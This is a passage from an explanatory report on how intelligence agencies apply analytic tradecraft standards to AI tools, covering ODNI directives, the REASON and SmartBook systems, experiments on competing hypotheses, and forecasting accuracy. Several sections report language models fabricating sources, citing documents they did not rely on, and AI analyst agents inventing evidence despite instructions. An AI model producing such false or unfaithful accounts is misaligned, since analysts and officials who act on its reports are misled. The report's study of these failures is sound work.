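| The allied service may have heard the story from the same crane operator. | Sources | Someone who knows both sources |
| The clerk first said "ten or twelve". | Uncertainty | The case officer, since she left it out of her report |

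Software can therefore find most of the problems, including the false description of the clerk as an eyewitness, which a tired reviewer might miss. But the error about the crane operator is probably the most damaging, because it makes one story look like two, and nothing in the draft reveals it.

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what an AI tool would need to do to meet the standards on assumptions and alternatives. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, gives the example of a surveillance team following a suspected spy. The tool should report that the suspect drove through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street before it calls the driving "evasive". It should then cite a source that explains why such driving might be an attempt to shake off surveillance. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool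 has to revise its conclusion. For each alternative explanation, it should point out where the evidence or reasoning is weak.

These are sensible requirements, and McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to meet them. A model that followed them might rewrite the missile paragraph like this:

> Country A probably received missiles in March. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. A source with indirect access and an allied service both reported the delivery (notes 1 and 3), and satellite images show long crates (note 2). We assume that the freighter carried no other cargo of that length. The crates could instead contain machine parts, but no available report supports this.

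This version would pass every check a program could make from the three documents. It still counts the crane operator twice, and that is the main reason for its "moderate" confidence. Its last sentence is true only of the documents the model received, because the search never found the customs record. A reader would have good reason to trust this draft more than the first, although it still contains the two most important errors.

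### What a model's citation proves

An Air Force intelligence unit has asked researchers how to verify that a language model follows Directive 203. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, which poses the question, warns that a model may fabricate its sources entirely and that the same request can produce different answers. It adds that a human analyst who behaved this way would not be trusted.

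Fabricated sources are the easiest problem to fix in a closed system. If every raw report has a code, ordinary software can look up each code in the draft and reject any that doesn't exist. It is harder to check whether a real document supports the sentence that cites it. In 2025 Kevin Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with web search on medical questions and found that about 30 percent of its statements had no support in the sources it cited. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

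In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries wrong. The test involved the open web, where pages move and are often copied, and current models are far stronger. An agency that searches its own coded reports should do much better. Even so, if each cited sentence has a 98 percent chance of being supported, an assessment with 30 such sentences has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence.

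AI agents playing the part of intelligence analysts have also reportedly invented evidence despite instructions to cite sources. The reports appear to originate from a blog post, *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026), rather than a formal study. Dimyanoglu built his team of agents as "a weekend project" to work through structured techniques. One person's experiment can show that the problem occurs, but not how often it would occur in a system that an agency had built and tested.

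Even a citation that supports its sentence may not show where the sentence came from. Some systems have the model write the citation along with the sentence, and others attach the closest matching passage afterwards. Either way, the model may have drawn the claim from its training data or from a different passage. Suppose the model learned in training that Country A has bought missiles by sea before. It might write "missiles" for that reason and then cite the clerk's report because the word appears there. A reviewer who opened the report would find the word and approve the sentence.

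In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2025), Jonas Wallat and colleagues distinguish correct citations, whose sources support the statement, from faithful ones, whose sources the model relied on. In their experiments, up to 57 percent of citations were not faithful. The distinction matters under Directive 206 because a source note is meant to identify what the analysis depends on.

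A reviewer can test for this by removing the clerk's report and running the request again. If the model still writes that missiles arrived, its claim didn't depend on that report. The test can mislead when another document contains the same claim, as the allied report does here, so the reviewer would have to remove both. Checking a whole assessment this way would be slow, but it would be worth doing for the two or three sentences an official is most likely to act on.

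### Citing an AI tool

ODNI first issued rules for citing AI on December 2, 2024, in the standard ICS 206-01. The standard covers public information, commercial data and the intelligence that analysts derive from them. Federal News Network reports that it also covers generative AI systems. According to Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so readers need enough detail to judge how far to trust it. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* says an analyst has to record the tool's name, its version and settings, where its training data came from, and how well it performs.

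Those details suit a program that finds aircraft in satellite images, because its developers can measure how many aircraft it misses and how often it mistakes something else for one. They suit a general language model less well. Companies seldom disclose their training data in full, and a model that translates news reports accurately may be poor at judging whether a government is bluffing. A reader would learn more from the exact request and the documents the model received than from a general score.

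The standard also leaves out the most sensitive sources. The missile draft was based on reports from a secret informant and an allied service, not on public or commercial information, so ICS 206-01 would not cover how the analyst should cite the model that wrote it. Directive 206 still requires her to cite the three reports, but her notes could be complete without mentioning the model.

### Who is responsible, and what the reader learns

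ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets the most general rules. It was signed three days before President Trump returned to office and amended afterwards. Intelligence staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis they derive from AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject a tool's recommendations. Agencies must audit their AI systems, list each model in a central registry and keep inputs traceable to outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

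Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example with a watermark. This requirement is broader than NGA's label for reports no person has touched, because it covers drafts an analyst has edited. Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources. The directive doesn't define "substantially". If an analyst used a model to list three explanations for a troop movement, then wrote every sentence herself, she and her supervisor could honestly disagree about whether she had to disclose it.

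The directive has other gaps:

- It mostly exempts free public AI tools that an agency has not modified, as long as staff use them lawfully. An analyst who checked a fact with a free chatbot, much as the police manager in Birmingham used Copilot, might not have to tell anyone.
- It applies to the intelligence agencies. Special Operations Command is a military command, so it is unclear whether the directive covered the report on the Chinese ship.
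- It makes "personnel" accountable without specifying whether that means the analyst who wrote the request, the colleague who reviewed the draft or the manager who released it.
- Its rules on audits and traceability don't tell analysts to save every request and answer.

McMahon wanted ODNI to settle the question of responsibility in Directive 203, which does not explicitly address technology. That has apparently not happened, since a list of directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists still gave the 2015 versions of Directives 203 and 206 in July 2026. One simple solution would be for a named analyst to sign each key judgment and confirm that she has read the reports behind it. Her name could be left out of the president's copy but kept on record in case the judgment turned out to be wrong.

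### What Congress has required

So far, Congress has legislated more on analysts' objectivity and AI management than on what an AI-assisted assessment must disclose. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires a yearly survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity. Five agencies must run their own surveys for two years, asking whether staff see bias or political influence and whether they reported it. The CIA is not among the five, but the yearly survey covers its staff. The law also requires separate training on the analytic standards, including how to report violations. Congress will receive a list of every assessment that staff have reported to the officials who handle such complaints.

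Those provisions could help if an AI checker began to favor certain conclusions, since analysts would probably notice before Congress did. But the surveys measure what people perceive, so they would miss a bias nobody had noticed.

Section 6602 of the same law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025), requires the head of each agency to track and evaluate how well its AI performs, including its efficacy, fairness, transparency and trustworthiness. The section does not require agencies to label AI text, cite the model or keep its answers. Other sections deal with applying AI policies to public models on classified systems and with banning the Chinese model DeepSeek from the agencies' systems.

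Section 6602 also relies on a chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies, a post that no statute had created. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether anyone held the post. This is a practical problem because Directive 505 leaves that officer to set up the model registry and write much of the detailed guidance. The House Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027 would put the post into law and "significantly" increase funding for advanced AI models. The bill's public text gives no figures, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* puts its budget recommendations in a classified annex. Outsiders therefore cannot compare how much Congress wants to spend on AI models and on checking them.

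### Britain's proposals for telling officials about AI

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned research on how to explain AI's part in an assessment to the people who act on it. For the resulting report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Alan Turing Institute spent seven months interviewing officials and ran an exercise with senior decision makers.

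The officials generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They also trusted an AI finding more when a non-AI source supported it. Both preferences are reasonable, but the second depends on the sources being independent. If a model summarizes an intercept and an analyst then reads the same intercept, her agreement confirms that the summary is accurate but adds no evidence that what the intercept says is true.

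Hughes and colleagues recommended six measures:

1. Standard terms for the limitations of AI, and a rule for when an assessment should mention that analysts used it.
2. Plain wording in the assessment, with technical details available on request.
3. A study of what training analysts need.
4. Basic training in AI for decision makers and their staff.
5. Optional expert briefings just before major decisions that depend on AI.
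6. Formal accreditation of the AI systems that analysts use.

Terms for describing how AI affects an assessment's reliability would probably help readers most, if they are specific enough. An official who reads "This assessment used AI" has no reason to trust any sentence more or less. If she reads "Our confidence is low because a model translated the only intercept and no linguist has checked it", she knows what is wrong and how to fix it. Optional briefings on AI are weaker, because an official in a crisis may skip them, and those who know least about AI may not realize that they need one.

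The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the work in a foreword, but that did not commit them to its six recommendations. It is unclear how many the government has adopted.

Hughes and colleagues also warn against avoiding AI. British analysts are supposed to cover the available information comprehensively, and they could break that rule by refusing to use a tool that can read far more of it. Directive 203 similarly requires analysis to draw on all available sources. NSA's chronology of the Gulf of Tonkin left out 53 of 59 relevant reports, so it would have failed that standard even with careful citations to the other six.

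### Do the standards improve accuracy?

ODNI grades a random sample of assessments every year. According to Riehle, two reviewers separately score each assessment from 0 to 3 on every standard except the eighth, accuracy, which is too difficult to judge. They then agree on a grade, which a third reviewer checks. The DIA has run a similar program since about 2008. In 2010 its head of analysis reported that assessments were steadily getting better at following the standards, but he did not mean that more of them were right.

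The grades may not measure even that very well. Riehle cites research by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, who found that scores for the same work can vary widely unless the reviewers train together. Van Gelder (2019) questioned whether the rating method is reliable or valid, and warned that a tired reviewer may end up "box-ticking", looking for superficial signs that an analyst followed the rules. Another critic, Josh Kerbel, fears that writing to a list of standards discourages creative thinking.

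AI makes box-ticking a bigger risk because a model can add an alternative explanation, a list of assumptions and a paragraph on uncertainty to any draft in a few seconds. The second missile paragraph would probably score well. If agencies' scores rise after they introduce AI, they will need other evidence before concluding that the analysis has improved.

The record since 2007 doesn't show whether the standards make judgments more accurate. Under the same standards, US agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 but misjudged how quickly the Afghan government would collapse in 2021. Nobody knows how they would have done without the standards. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA official whom Riehle cites, thinks the rules help analysts avoid common mistakes but cannot guarantee an accurate judgment. That is probably right, and it fits Robert Jervis's view that better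 methods would have made the Iraq estimate less certain without reversing it. A less certain estimate would still have been an improvement, because a wrong judgment does less harm if readers can see that it depends on one man whom the CIA has never interviewed.

Accuracy can be measured, though with difficulty. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts who had attached numerical probabilities to their judgments. The forecasts were mostly accurate and, if anything, underconfident. ODNI could do something similar with its own archive, which holds years of graded assessments, including many forecasts that events have since settled. Reviewers could compare how often "likely" events happened in the best-graded and worst-graded assessments. They would have to match assessments on similar questions, since analysts may take more care over the hardest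 questions and still get more of them wrong.

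## Tests of structured methods, AI checkers and AI forecasts

Experiments are needed to show whether a method helps analysts reach the right answer, since grades can show only whether they followed the rules. Psychologists have run such experiments on the best-known structured technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, designed it to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986.

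### Competing hypotheses, step by step

The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and divides it into eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different views.
2. List the evidence and assumptions for and against each one, including things that should have happened but have not.
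3. Put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and rate how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.
5. Rank the hypotheses by how much evidence contradicts them.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report the likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

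An analysis of the missile shipment to Country A could produce this table. Scores run from 2 for a very good fit to −2 for a strong contradiction, a common version of the scale. "Decoy" means empty crates meant to look like missiles.

| Evidence | Missiles | Drilling pipe | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite image shows long crates. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The clerk's cousin believed they held missiles. | 2 | −1 | 1 |
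| A customs record lists drilling pipe. | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| No guards or missile crews came to the port. | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Total of the minus scores | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The image fits all three hypotheses, so the analyst removes it. She then adds up only the minus scores, because evidence that fits one hypothesis may fit others too. The missile hypothesis comes last, and the other two tie. In step 6 she asks whether guards might have arrived after the satellite passed. Without the row about guards, the totals are −1, −1 and 0, and the decoy hypothesis leads.

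That result exposes a weakness in counting only contradictions. Deception can explain almost any evidence, so it collects few minus scores. Heuer sensibly advises analysts to keep deception on the list until they have disproved it or searched for it thoroughly, but counting only contradictions can then rank it first. The CIA made a similar mistake when it dismissed Iraq's finished rockets as a trick.

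The table also has no set place for the base rate, the share of similar cases in which each hypothesis turned out to be true. If 19 of the last 20 freighters with long crates had carried pipe, that should count heavily. The method does not correct for circular reporting either. Adding the allied service's report gives drilling pipe a second minus, even if the ally heard the story from the same crane operator.

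### Fifty analysts and four tribes

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, who averaged 14 months' experience. Half took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it, while the others worked however they liked. All had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each fact was in each tribe. The correct answer by Bayes' rule was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 percent.

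| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scores | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Some totals are lower because not everyone wrote down enough to score. Someone guessing at random would have picked the right tribe one time in four, so neither group did well. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The figures are compatible with ACH making analysts right about 29 percentage points more often, or 24 points less often.

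An analyst who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the population shares would have given the Acanda a probability of 36 percent and chosen them. The Acanda were only 5 percent of the population, and their true probability was 8 percent, the lowest of the four groups.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the numerical probabilities from the same experiment, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other. The one clear benefit was that analysts with ACH were much better at judging which facts were useful, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. Their probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, compared with 21 for the other analysts, a difference that could be due to chance.

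Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's central rule and counted just the evidence against each tribe. A defender of ACH could object to the experiment on those grounds, but it tested the method as people use it, which is what an agency needs to know. A better objection is that the researchers supplied all four hypotheses, so they could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, such as an Egyptian war for limited territory in 1973.

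Later experiments didn't support ACH either. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) found no advantage for ACH when 227 people judged evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a procedure based on Bayes' rule. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them deal with overlapping evidence, the problem that made Curveball's story look well supported.

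The Cipher Brief argues that AI makes it more feasible to test competing hypotheses, which used to take so long. Software would fix some of the faults in the British experiment, where only one of the 25 ACH analysts applied the scoring scale consistently and nine reached a conclusion that contradicted their own table. But even a program that filled in the table perfectly would still leave out base rates unless someone changed the method.

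AI tools could be more useful for showing that the evidence doesn't settle a question. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a program in which a person and a language model lay out an argument together. In its example, an analyst uses five public reports to compare two opposed five-year forecasts about the supply of rare-earth magnets, and most of the evidence fits both. An official would benefit from knowing this before choosing between the forecasts, although the example is a demonstration rather than a trial.

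### Correcting and averaging

Two simple calculations helped the British analysts more than ACH did. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other group. The first calculation changes the probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100. For example, if an analyst gives the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which add up to 120, it subtracts five points from each. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. The second calculation averages the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9 points, 61 percent less than the original.

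That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25 percent would have been off by only 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst after correction. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging reduced the error in random answers by a similar amount, because extreme guesses cancel out. But averaging random answers never put the tribes in the right order. The order did steadily improve when the analysts' answers were averaged, so the analysts did know something, and averaging helped to reveal it.

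Adding a second and then a third analyst brought significant gains, but adding a fourth did not. *Better Together* reached a similar number for grading reports. Its 15 reviewers graded 64 reports against criteria based on Directive 203, and single reviewers were so inconsistent that the paper recommends at least three for each report.

Averaging forecasts can offset one analyst's error, but it can also hide a correct minority view. Suppose that in October 1973 five of Israel's six senior analysts had put the chance of war at 80 percent and the sixth, Zeira, had put it at 5 percent. The average would have been 68 percent, high enough to justify calling up reserves. But if 97 of 100 analysts in 2023 had given Hamas's invasion plan a 1 percent chance and three had given it 60 percent, the average would have been under 3 percent. An agency that averages judgments should therefore also show officials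 the highest and lowest figures and the reasons for them.

### How often ordinary forecasts are right

Most of the failures described so far became famous because an inquiry investigated them, so they are a poor guide to how often analysts are wrong. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) is a better guide because it includes every usable forecast from a large set of Canadian reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. According to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014), the forecasts came from two teams covering the Middle East and Africa in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat.

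Of the 1,514 forecasts, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. The analysts could not have achieved this by always predicting that nothing would happen, because even the more common of the two outcomes occurred only about 60 percent of the time. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

The analysts were most underconfident on hard or important questions. When they gave an event a 75 percent chance, it happened more than 75 percent of the time. Mandel and Barnes found that moving each forecast further from 50 percent, for example from 75 to 90 percent or from 25 to 10, cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

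Mandel and Barnes calculated their correction from hundreds of forecasts whose outcomes they knew. A language model that removes "probably" from a draft has no such record and will strengthen bad judgments along with good ones, so their result doesn't justify letting a model make such edits. The correction also moved 90 percent to 100, which leaves no room for rare surprises. An agency would be wiser to stop at 97 or 98 percent.

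About a fifth of the numerical Canadian forecasts had no clear outcome, and others had no number, although counting these as uncertain did not change the result much. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, suspect that many questions were easy, since over half of the answers were almost perfect and 96 percent covered less than a year. They also point out that the scoring treats every error alike, so an analyst whose only error was missing the start of a world war would have an excellent score.

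Even so, the results seem reasonably stable. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them, which were again accurate and underconfident. A six percent error rate would still mean about 90 wrong forecasts among the original 1,514. An accurate service can therefore still make mistakes regularly, and a few of them may be disastrous.

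Training can also improve forecasts. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. People did better if they were trained in probability or worked in teams that shared their reasoning. These results are more encouraging than those for ACH, perhaps because the training taught people to use base rates.

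### REASON: an AI critic for human drafts

The most direct attempt to use AI to correct analysts' work is REASON, short for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited proposals for it in March 2023. IARPA's *REASON* compares the planned tool to a grammar checker that looks for problems with evidence and reasoning. The analyst writes the draft, and the software suggests evidence she has overlooked, including evidence against her view, and points out strong and weak arguments. HSToday defines weak reasoning as a justification that contains a logical flaw or fails to support the judgment.

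A useful comment on the missile assessment might be that the draft does not mention a customs record listing drilling pipe on the freighter. Another might be that crates of that length could hold either missiles or pipe.

Unlike the CIA's planned assistants, REASON comes in only after the analyst has committed to a view. That protects her independence, though it may make her defensive.

There is not yet any public evidence that REASON works. IARPA promised that an independent team would test the systems, but it does not appear to have published any results. DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips to improve intel reports* describes two phases, of 24 and 18 months, so if work began in late 2023, the second would end around spring 2027.

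The number of false objections will matter as much as the number of good ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts have a serious gap. If a checker finds eight of the gaps but also objects wrongly to 18 of the sound drafts, fewer than a third of its objections will be right, and busy analysts may start to ignore them. Two of the 74 drafts that receive no objection will still have a serious gap, and because of automation bias, reviewers may check those two less carefully than they would have without the software.

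### Analysts with and without AI

An earlier system, SmartBook, wrote the first draft itself. Reddy, Lee and colleagues designed it after interviewing ten intelligence analysts with government and military experience (*SMARTBOOK*, 2023). It groups news articles into major events, generates questions about each event and answers them with summaries that link to their sources. An expert analyst who edited the summaries on the war in Ukraine removed less than 2.5 percent of the text and mostly added evidence.

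The low figure could mean that the drafts were accurate, or that editors tend to leave fluent drafts alone. To tell which, the researchers would have needed other analysts to write about the same events without a draft, and judges who did not know which reports had started from a draft. Six of the ten analysts interviewed favored a fairly hands-off approach, like reviewing a junior colleague's work. The comparison is risky because a junior colleague who is unsure will often say so.

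*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a harder task, using three training exercises in which analysts have to uncover a hidden plot from 41 to 111 short reports, many of them irrelevant. Models of the GPT-4 generation mostly summarized the reports and missed the connections between them, even with extra software to organize the evidence. This result is out of date, because those models could not always read a whole exercise at once, while current models easily can and reason far better. A new test would need new exercises, since current models may have seen the solutions to these popular ones in training.

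No public trial seems to have randomly assigned working intelligence analysts to work with or without AI and measured the accuracy of their judgments. The closest evidence comes from forecasting by the public. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave 991 people questions about future events. Those with an assistant based on GPT-4 were roughly a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker model that made no forecasts. An assistant instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates helped about as much as one instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Perhaps people benefited from discussing the question with any capable model, in which case the result would be weak evidence about whether they could recognize bad advice.

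### AI forecasters against the best humans

Forecasting is the part of analysis where AI and people are easiest to compare, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80 percent for an event that happens scores 0.04. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

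The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests models only on questions about future events, so they cannot have learned the answers. In October 2025, the institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Models had already overtaken the general public. If the trend continued, the institute expected them to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. An AI system from the British company Mantic placed eighth among more than 500 entrants in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, in summer 2025.

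Models have improved a lot since then, so these results probably understate what they can do now. AI may well have caught up with the superforecasters already. The scores are not comparable with the Canadian analysts' average of 0.074, because the questions were different and may have been easier.

If AI forecasts are this good, agencies may have to rethink how they divide work between analysts and AI. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a student policy memo by Bokhari, proposes that AI do most of the drafting so that analysts can concentrate on forecasting. The opposite arrangement may work better for well-covered questions. An AI system could supply a probability, and analysts could spend their time on questions it cannot answer, such as whether a secret source is lying.

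### Secret, sparse and deceptive evidence

The failures of ACH probably carry over to real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that does not help with complete and truthful evidence is unlikely to help with worse evidence. Their argument is reasonable for the scoring, but the method's first step, listing hypotheses, may help more in real cases than it did in the experiment.

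Averaging estimates reduces errors that differ from one analyst to the next, but not an error they share. If 50 analysts read Curveball's reports and put the chance of mobile laboratories between 70 and 90 percent, their average of about 80 will be more stable than any single estimate but still far too high, because the laboratories did not exist. The same applies to averaging the answers of ten language models that retrieve the same planted article.

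AI forecasting scores carry over least to intelligence work. ForecastBench draws many of its questions from prediction markets and regularly updated data, where public information is plentiful, and nobody is trying to mislead the forecasters about most of them. A model asked whether a closed government will attack its neighbor may have only three raw reports, one of them deliberately false. The model can still supply a useful base rate, such as how often similar troop build-ups have led to war, and analysts often forget to look for one.

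An agency could compare models with analysts by having both answer the same secret questions before the outcomes are known, then recording what happened. Old cases are a poor substitute because a model asked about Egypt's forces on October 5, 1973, for example, has already been trained on accounts of the war that began the next day.

### Are failures inevitable?

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Betts, gives the classic reason to doubt any of these reforms. It argues that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence before a surprise is usually ambiguous, officials interpret it through what they already believe, and no procedure removes either problem. Each reform also brings its own errors. Analysts who warn more readily raise more false alarms, and officials stop listening. A devil's advocate becomes a ritual, and if several agencies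 argue their case, leaders can pick the answer they prefer. Betts still favored modest improvements, but he thought governments should also prepare to survive intelligence failures.

The history of ACH supports him. Mandel and colleagues trace the wide use of structured techniques to the reforms that followed September 11 and the Iraq war. ACH, the best-known of these techniques, then led trained analysts to ignore base rates and contradict their own scores. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) suggest that several accepted practices may be lowering the quality of analysis, because agencies adopted them without testing them. An AI checker would be another such practice if reviewers assumed that any work it didn't flag was sound.

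But some improvements reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Suppose that of 100 military build-ups, five lead to war, and an agency warns of three of those wars and raises 10 false alarms. If it simply warns more readily, it might warn of four wars but raise 30 false alarms. Betts described this exchange, and Tetlock and Mellers call it the easiest response to a public failure. If the agency gets better at distinguishing build-ups that lead to war from those that don't, it might warn of four wars with the same 10 false alarms.

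By this test, correcting the Canadian forecasts for underconfidence would not answer Betts. The correction brings the percentages closer to how often the events happen, but it leaves the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot help an agency decide which threats to warn about first. Averaging improved the ranking of the tribes, and in the tournament, training and teamwork made people more accurate. But nobody has shown that these gains hold up when an adversary is determined to deceive.

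Betts is therefore right that failures will continue, but their number is not fixed. If the Canadian teams had halved their errors, they would still have made about 45 wrong forecasts in seven years. An agency can find out whether a reform has reduced its errors or only replaced one kind with another by counting both missed events and false alarms before and after the change. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) says that most intelligence organizations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts.
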